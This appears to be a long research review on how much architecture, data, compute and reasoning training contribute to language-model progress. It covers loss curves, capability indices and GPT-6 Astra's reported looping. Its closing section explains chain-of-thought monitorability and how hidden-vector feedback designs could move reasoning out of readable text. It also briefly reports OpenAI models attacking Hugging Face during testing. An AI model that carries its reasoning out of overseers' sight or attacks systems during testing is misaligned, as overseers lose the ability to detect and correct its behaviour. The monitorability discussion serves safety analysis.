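| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Gated feed-forward network (SwiGLU) | Ungated network (GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains overlapped heavily. When the team reversed the changes to normalization, position encoding, feed-forward network and schedule together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results multiply to 3.55. (Individual training runs, rather than fitted curves, give 2.7.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine.

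The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, grew with scale. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the scaling exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed how the design scales.

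The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, and added a two-fold gain for sparse experts, an estimate taken from earlier studies.

| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the model too large for its data | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
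| Everything else, including sparse experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

At 10¹⁶ operations, the same innovations together are worth only about 20-fold.

The 72% probably understates the share of progress this method credits to architecture. The LSTMs in the comparison already had a good balance of size and data. If the transformers are balanced too, the change of architecture alone gives a factor of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300, which is 88% of the logarithmic gain. The calculation counts the two factors separately because developers before 2022 followed scaling advice that made their models too large. Leaving out better data also raises the share of everything the calculation includes.

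The long extrapolation is the main weakness. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and all the models read passages of only 128 tokens. If the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves stay fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to about 36,000, though the transformer and the better balance remain the largest contributors throughout. Ho objects that the team had to extend the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude, and that the exponents might change over that span.

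Some independent evidence supports the idea that certain gains appear only at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorted innovations into compute-dependent ones, which need a lot of compute to be useful, and compute-independent ones. In the paper's small test model, the compute-dependent innovations did nothing or made it slightly worse, while the others helped. All the compute-dependent innovations it examined change the attention mechanism, and they may have failed to help partly because small models usually process short texts, which give attention less work. But changes to attention don't always become more valuable with scale. The measured advantage of Kimi Linear's hybrid design fell slightly as its models grew.

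Measured progress can continue without any new ideas if a few old innovations become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains the same kind of sparse-expert transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of a dense transformer. Both measurements are correct, so a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless we know which older design is the baseline.

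### How the order of counting changes the credit

Scale-dependence also means there is no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and architecture. Suppose a new design is equivalent to having 2 times the compute at small scale and 10 times at 1,000 times that scale. If a laboratory working at the small scale adopts the design and also increases its compute 1,000-fold, matching the result with the old design would take 10,000 times its original compute.

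The two changes multiply together, so researchers take logarithms to get shares that add up. The shares depend on which change the researchers count first.

| Order | Gain from the design | Gain from compute | Architecture's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design first | 2 | 5,000 | log 2 / log 10,000 = 7.5% |
| More compute first | 10 | 1,000 | log 10 / log 10,000 = 25% |

The new design alone gives a factor of 2 at the small scale, and compute alone gives a factor of 1,000 with the old design. Multiplied together, these give 2,000. The remaining factor of 5 exists only because the laboratory changed both. The first row counts all of it as a gain from compute, and the second row counts all of it as a gain from the design.

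A common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages the shares over every possible order. Here architecture's share is about 16%. Ho et al. and Mertens et al. use Shapley values for some of their results. The method divides credit fairly, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without the new design. A laboratory that already has the larger budget would lose a factor of 10 by going back to the old design, whatever architecture's average share is.

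The effect is just as large with the figures for real models. Between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² operations, compute grows 1.3 million-fold, while the value of all the algorithmic innovations in the MIT reconstruction rises from about 20-fold to 3,360-fold. The innovations' share of the total improvement is then 13% if we count them before the growth in compute and 37% if we count them after it.

### The nanoGPT records

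In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. They all use the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Neither a bigger model nor a better collection of text can explain this speedup.

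In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) had the AI model Claude assign each record to one category, such as architecture or optimizer. Architecture contributed the most, but the category is broad enough to include new activation functions and extra connections between layers, and many records combined several kinds of change. Almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations rather than from using the chips better.

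The contestants made these gains in two years, but they started from a recipe similar to GPT-2's and could use everything the field had learned since 2019. Gundlach therefore spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over seven years, which gives 1.6-fold a year. His team's earlier experiments imply almost the same rate at about 10¹⁸ operations. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both methods cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.9-fold and the speedrun rate gives 6.8-fold.

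Some of the winning tricks probably work only in the contest, and its founder, Keller Jordan, has said he doesn't expect all of them to scale. But when contributors applied the methods to a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller. At least one method from the contest, the Muon optimizer, is now used to train large models, but it is part of the training recipe rather than the architecture.

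### Better data in place of better algorithms

None of these experiments measures improvements in training text, and the curves of Ho and colleagues don't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data, which is hidden in such estimates, is the main cause of recent progress. In his experience, few algorithmic improvements of the past three years had a massive effect. The ones he names are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, both of which depend heavily on their data. He considers smaller experts and better balancing between them minor improvements. Meanwhile, developers replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered and often artificial text that resembles the tasks they want models to do.

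Ho finds the argument plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved ten-fold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. He doubts that their architectures differ enough to explain that. Data could help through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. However, that comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

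Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a public model recipe, which covered both the architecture and settings such as the optimizer. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and newer recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

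The two gains overlap. Multiplied together they would give a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The share credited to each therefore depends, here too, on which is counted first. If each separate figure is the gain from changing only that part of the 2019 combination, the model recipes account for 48% of the logarithmic gain when counted first and 8% when counted last. The experiment therefore supports the claim that data contributed more, but "mostly data" could mean anything from a slight majority of the gain to nearly all of it.

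The choice of test may also favor data. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and filtered web text can be close to their subject matter. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the much smaller collection from 2019, but it might have done better on a test of law or programming.

Gundlach replies that developers mainly learned to use data better. The programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the smallest GPT-2 on a commonsense test using fewer than 10 billion tokens of filtered text, while the original may have used 100 billion. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection about ten times over, and a model learns less from repeated text. Gundlach suspects that better quality alone, with the same amount of text, brought a two- to four-fold gain over that period.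 He is more sympathetic to the data explanation for specialized tests such as FrontierMath.

Patel and Han themselves caution against dismissing work on models. They argue that its main value was making larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, which a small experiment can't measure. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need far more text than strict filters leave.

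Ho concludes that better data and scale-dependent designs are both important, but he is not sure that together they account for the measured rates of progress. He notes that models improved over the previous year even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that need extra compute to be useful.

### What the historical studies leave out after 2023

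The MIT reconstruction ends in 2023, and Patel and Han's newest recipe, OLMo 2, is a dense model, so neither includes the very sparse models that have since become standard. The reconstruction credits sparse experts with a factor of 2, whereas the Ling team's later comparison with a dense model gave more than 7. Replacing the 2 with 7 raises the reconstruction's total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the experts' share of the logarithmic gain from 9% to 21%. This adjustment is rough, because the Ling comparison used newer methods and gains overlap, but it suggests that architecture contributed more after 2023 than we would expect from the small refinements of the years before.

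Training changed at least as much as architecture. In work cited by the MIT study, Ho and a colleague at Epoch AI estimate that the move to reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. That gain came from the training recipe, and it requires longer answers. The loss curves that laboratories published in 2026 cover these newer models, but they can't separate the effects of architecture and data either.

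### Why a falling price is not the same as a better design

People often cite falling prices as a sign of algorithmic progress. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

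The price of an answer is roughly the product of four things:

price = tokens per answer × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Architecture mainly affects the second. Cheaper chips and better software for running models reduce the third, and competition reduces the fourth. The number of operations per token can also fall without a new design. If a developer replaces a model with 40 billion active parameters with one that has 10 billion, and trains the smaller model on enough extra text to match the larger one's performance, each token takes a quarter of the computation. The architecture is the same, and training the smaller model may have taken more compute.

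DeepSeek cut its prices by a little more than half when it moved to sparse attention, a rare case in which architecture was probably the main cause of a price cut. It would take nine or ten halvings to match the fall in price from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna.

The measured price decline also depends on what researchers count. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at five- to ten-fold a year and attributes it to competition, hardware and algorithms. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the posted prices of 3,208 models over 2025 and 2026. The price of a token from the same model fell by only about 10% a year. The quality-adjusted price roughly halved each year, far less than a 13-fold drop. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Roodman follows whichever model reaches a fixed score most cheaply, while Zhu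 covers the whole market, which may explain much of the difference.

Prices can also fall quickly without much change in what the best models can do. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the least training compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. They think such efficiency gains are one cause of falling prices. In the same data, however, scale alone could account for all of the improvement in the best models.

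## Loss curves and capability scores from 2022 to 2026

Most of the historical studies stop before reasoning models became common, so they miss the years in which benchmark scores rose fastest. Evidence about frontier models in those years comes from outsiders' tests of released models and from the pretraining loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models in late 2026.

### When capability scores began to rise faster

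No single benchmark covers the whole period, because a test that was hard in 2022 is too easy for recent models. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, this puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI uses a formula of this kind for a related index of mathematics:

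probability of a correct answer = *σ*(*a* · (*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above a question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model 20 points above it does so 88% of the time. The scale has no natural unit, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

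The best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, instead measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

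Both changes came roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the connection by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best described three of the measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

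The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that have not been a focus of reinforcement learning. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

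The timing doesn't prove that reasoning training was the cause, because developers changed several things within a few months. Epoch AI mentions heavier use of reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the long chains of thought. Closed laboratories could also have changed their architectures in those months without disclosing it.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from May 2024, and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, had roughly equal pretraining loss. Epoch AI gives them index scores of 128.3 and 146.8, with uncertainty ranges that are far apart. The 18.5-point gap is a little more than a year of progress at the recent frontier rate, which Epoch AI has estimated at 16.6 points a year. A base model that predicts text better can't explain this gap.

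By contrast, GPT-4.5, released two months before o3, was a larger model with a clearly lower loss but no reasoning training.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 0.91 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Near GPT-4's | 128.3 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Lower, near that of the later GPT-5.5 | 137.2 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Near GPT-4o's | 146.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Near GPT-4's | 152.0 |

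GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 9 points and o3 beat GPT-4o by about 18, so reasoning training seems to have added about twice as many points as a big improvement in pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) goes further and concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

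I would expect that conclusion to be mostly right, but equal loss does not mean equal architecture.

OpenAI has not published the design of either model. o3's base model could have reached the same loss with fewer operations per token, and attention that needed less compute could have made its long chains of thought practical.

DeepSeek's models provide a check, because their architecture is public. R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, and V3.2-Exp scored 144.7 that September. The main architectural change between them was sparse attention, which left scores about the same in DeepSeek's matched comparison. Most of the 5.4-point gain therefore came from further training.

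At nearly constant loss, the scores of OpenAI's models rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, compared with the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov measured in open models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ivanov included only reasoning models and so left out the jump when reasoning training first arrived. From o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, to GPT-5.2 a year later, the score rose by 9.7 points, just above Ivanov's range of 4.8 to 9.0.

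### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki published the loss figures on 22 November 2026, partly to support a proposal for shared limits on training. They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and all measure loss on one fixed set of code from OpenAI's private codebase.

Private code makes a good test because a model can't have memorized it from the internet. OpenAI had used it this way for years. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among that model's developers, quotes one as saying "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

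Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, estimates from the chart that loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed internal model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall with GPT-5.3.

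*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

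OpenAI's loss, shown in the first line, fell quickly at first, stayed nearly flat for years apart from GPT-4.5, and then fell quickly again. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, roughly what a steady rate of 0.022 a year would produce over the whole period from 2022 to early 2026.

### What scaling laws would predict

Standard scaling laws predict that the fall in loss gradually slows. Suppose that loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible part, and that compute grows tenfold every year. Loss then falls by 10.9% a year, so a loss of 1.00 drops by 0.11 in the first year and 0.10 in the second. The slowdown is sharper if part of the loss is irreducible.

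For loss to fall faster, effective compute must therefore grow much faster. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better designs, data and methods. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow in a year to produce each of METR's two rates, starting from a loss of 0.90.

| Assumption | Loss falls by 0.022 | Loss falls by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| No irreducible loss, exponent 0.05 | 1.6-fold | 45-fold |
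| Irreducible loss of 0.5, exponent 0.25 | 1.25-fold | 7-fold |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which assumption is closer to the truth for this set of code, and how remarkable 2026 was depends heavily on the answer. The slow years look odd under either assumption, because Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone were worth 2.8-fold a year up to 2023. That figure may be too high, but developers were also spending more on compute.

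The loss curve may have stayed flat in these years because OpenAI used its improvements to make models cheaper. A laboratory with a more efficient architecture can train a better model for the same money, or it can train a smaller one that predicts text equally well and costs less to run. The second choice leaves the loss unchanged, so a flat curve is poor evidence that architectures did not improve.

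### Why OpenAI's loss may have fallen so suddenly

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the jump matches what was already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the delayed research and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another large training run, since such runs take three to four months by outside estimates. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

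A backlog is a good explanation for a sharp break at one company. But a backlog runs out, so if OpenAI's loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, something else must be contributing. The internal model already continues the decline beyond GPT-6.2, though one more model is weak evidence.

Even if gw is right, the two-year backlog of research might include new architectures, better data and a better optimizer, which would all show up in the same few months.

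Other critics suspect the measurement is flawed. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it introduced GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.94 instead of 0.91, which would hide more than a year of progress at the slow rate. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

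OpenAI also acknowledges that the set of held-out code is small. This is a limited problem because every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. A greater risk is that the code favors recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that developers now emphasize code more in training, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other text. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, its later models might also predict that code unusually well.

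Ivanov checked the first of these concerns on open models, using code, web pages and miscellaneous text that all dated from after the models' training cutoffs. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result barely depended on which kind he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but OpenAI may have shifted its training toward code more than the developers of the open models did.

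### Anthropic's curve

A second laboratory's data would help show whether the break was specific to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was also first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not the levels.

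This fits gw's account of OpenAI fairly well, since a company without a stalled period would have less of a backlog to release. But if Anthropic's acceleration is real, OpenAI's backlog can't have caused it, and some improvement in pretraining must have reached both companies at about the same time. That improvement could have come from more compute, AI help with research or new architectures.

Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the capability scores of Anthropic's models, including on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with almost no change in loss. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggests the same effect, but Kaplan can see what changed between Anthropic's models.

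### Why the indices show no break in 2026

If loss reflects intelligence, and OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026, capability scores should have sped up too. But neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index, used in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), shows a break at the corresponding time.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that received less review than METR's full reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes good use of a long chain of thought can score higher with the same loss. Both indices let models write at length, so they reward both abilities. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two.

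On this account, scores rose in 2024 and 2025 because models learned to use long outputs, while loss hardly moved. In 2026, better pretraining produced part of the gain. Scores could therefore have risen at a steady rate even though the causes changed. The researchers offer this only as a possibility, and it would be something of a coincidence, since gains from long outputs would have to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up.

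Researchers could test this by giving every model the same small limit on output tokens. Scores should then follow loss more closely, rising slowly until early 2026 and sharply afterward.

Another possible explanation is that the indices smooth out breaks. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) suggests that scores may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. The statistical method also partly determines the units, so a steady rise of 16 points a year need not mean that ability is increasing steadily.

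Architecture could contribute to either ability in METR's account, so the distinction between loss and output tokens doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. A more efficient design can lower loss, and more efficient attention makes long chains of thought more practical in both training and use.

### The dispute over Anthropic's speedup

Anthropic's capability scores do show a recent acceleration. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that growth in training compute did not speed up over the period. METR's best guess is that AI help with research caused most of the acceleration. It thinks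 other factors probably also contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in which the overall frontier's acceleration in 2024 reflected faster progress at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025. Each company's progress has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Anthropic's speedup might likewise have come from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

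This objection is serious because it explains two similar events with one cause that Kaplan confirms had a large effect. But two facts suggest it is incomplete. Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.6 on the index, 7.5 points above the company's best model from the previous October. Some of the benefit of reasoning came well before the break, so the objection holds only if Anthropic later scaled up its reasoning training. And reinforcement learning barely affects pretraining loss, so it can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

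The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. dprkay redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. Scale alone could cause such a jump. dprkay thinks METR is right about the current pace, but that progress for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times the old rate. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring as a major factor, and one favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted.

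If AI assistance caused the speedup, OpenAI's data on its own research might show a similar one. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding tools roughly tenfold between July and November, while the number of experiments per researcher almost leveled off, and cites this as evidence against METR's conclusion. The evidence is indirect at best, since researchers could make faster progress by choosing better experiments rather than running more of them, and the two companies may use AI differently.

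A broader objection is that none of these scores measures ordinary work well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation implies that in September 2026 the best models can complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes. Benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers, and real work is messier. The gap doesn't disprove the acceleration, but doubling the rate of improvement on benchmarks may correspond to a much smaller change in useful work.

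### What laboratories would have to disclose

None of these curves isolates the effect of architecture. Pretraining loss excludes reinforcement learning, but it still depends on model size, compute, data and the optimizer as well as architecture. Capability scores depend on all of these and also on post-training and longer outputs. The steep part of OpenAI's curve includes the Astra models, whose architecture OpenAI has not published.

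Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of the date. If the new models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, more compute explains the fall in 2026. If they lie below it, better designs, data or training methods must have helped, though the chart wouldn't show which.

To separate the effects of architecture and data, a laboratory could train small models that combine its 2023 architecture with its 2026 data, and its 2026 architecture with its 2023 data, much as Patel and Han did with public recipes. It would need to do this at several scales and tune the settings for each combination. It could then publish the compute-equivalent gains without revealing the designs. It could also apply identical reinforcement learning to an old and a new base model and report scores at several output lengths, which would show how much the architecture adds to reasoning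 beyond its effect on loss.

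## GPT-6 Astra and the question of hidden reasoning

GPT-6 Astra reportedly changed its architecture, and it made a very large jump on one benchmark. It is a single model with an unpublished design, so it can't show how much architecture adds to capability in general. It also started an argument over whether looping makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

### What is known about the design

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, or looping. The source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

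Pachocki responded on X the next day that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" (statement reproduced in Raschka). He neither confirmed nor denied looping, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him to the same post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If Kahn is right, this comes close to confirming looping. He adds that Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture later.

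Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that twice as many ordinary blocks would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), dated 5 December, still called Astra "reportedly" a looped transformer. The reports don't specify how many layers repeat or how often. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers either, so outsiders can't convert the factor of two into a number of layers. Pachocki's statement dates from September, so it doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

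### Why looping can't take the credit for the jump

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. With the same harness as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8%. Even this same-harness gain of 55 points is about five times the largest gain in Zhipu's controlled test of looping.

OpenAI published scores for both models on many other tests, and the gains vary greatly.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
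|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, computer use | 76.9 | 92.7 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| DeepSWE, programming | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

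Sol already scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond, so Astra could improve only slightly on those tests. Its scores on DeepSWE and the Artificial Analysis index hardly changed, even though they were far from the maximum. A deeper network should help with many kinds of reasoning, but several of Astra's largest gains came on tasks in which a model operates software or acts step by step in an unfamiliar environment. Targeted reinforcement learning would explain that pattern at least as well as looping. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for models to practice on during reinforcement learning.

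According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. It was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. In the SMELT experiments, looping was equivalent to at most 22% more compute. Raschka credits Astra's success mainly to better training recipes and data, and thinks The Information overestimated what looping contributed.

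Without a matched pair of models that differ only in looping, Astra's scores are compatible with a modest benefit from looping or with none.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Suppose a model has 100 blocks. Attention can carry what block 30 computes for one token to later tokens, but only into the blocks above block 30. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result stays in the cache but can never return to the bottom of the stack for further processing. A chain of dependent steps therefore ends after 100 blocks, however many tokens the model has read. To continue the chain, the model has to write a token, which then enters at block 1.

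A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. The model must therefore spread a long calculation over many tokens, and because it learned from human writing, those tokens are mostly ordinary language that people can read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Pachocki co-wrote, describes this as a fragile opportunity for AI safety. Chains of thought don't record everything that happens inside a model, but they have proved useful. Hashim notes that reading them helped OpenAI catch misbehavior while training a model in 2025. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

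Safety researchers use "neuralese" for reasoning that a model carries out in hidden vectors instead of text. An ordinary transformer already does some of this within each pass through its blocks. These researchers worry about designs that would let a model do much more of it.

### Looping within a token and feedback across tokens

Looping lets the model do more computation before it chooses each token, but only the chosen token returns to the model's input, so a long chain of reasoning must still pass through text.

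Feedback across tokens removes that restriction. In Coconut, which researchers at Meta proposed in December 2024, the model can reason for several steps without writing anything. It uses the vector from the top of the stack as the next input, in place of a token's embedding.

The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, keeps the written token and sends the vector along with it. The input for token *t* is

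*u*ₜ = (*W*_H *h*ₜ₋₁) ⊙ *σ*(*W*_G *e*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous position's vector at the top of the stack, *e*ₜ is the embedding of the token the model has just written, and *W*_H and *W*_G are learned matrices. *σ* maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden vector supplies the content, and the written token controls how much of each part gets through. In the cup puzzle, such a model could keep the ball's position in the vector while writing about something else. The change adds less than 1% to the computation for each new token.

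Training is harder because each position needs the finished vector from the one before, so the model can't train on every position of a text at once, as an ordinary model does. Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback by running the whole text through the model, shifting the top vectors one place to the right, and running the text again with those vectors as part of the input. They trained without feedback for the first three-quarters of the run and then added the extra passes. When they trained with at most two passes, the feedback became unstable if repeated many times. Using three passes in 3% of the batches kept it stable.

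They tested the method on models with 1 billion parameters. The table compares one of these models, trained on 200 billion tokens and then instruction-tuned, with ordinary transformers. It gives the model's scores with the feedback switched off and on. The programming scores allow three attempts.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Ordinary, 200 billion tokens | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
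| GSM8K, school mathematics | 64.5 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
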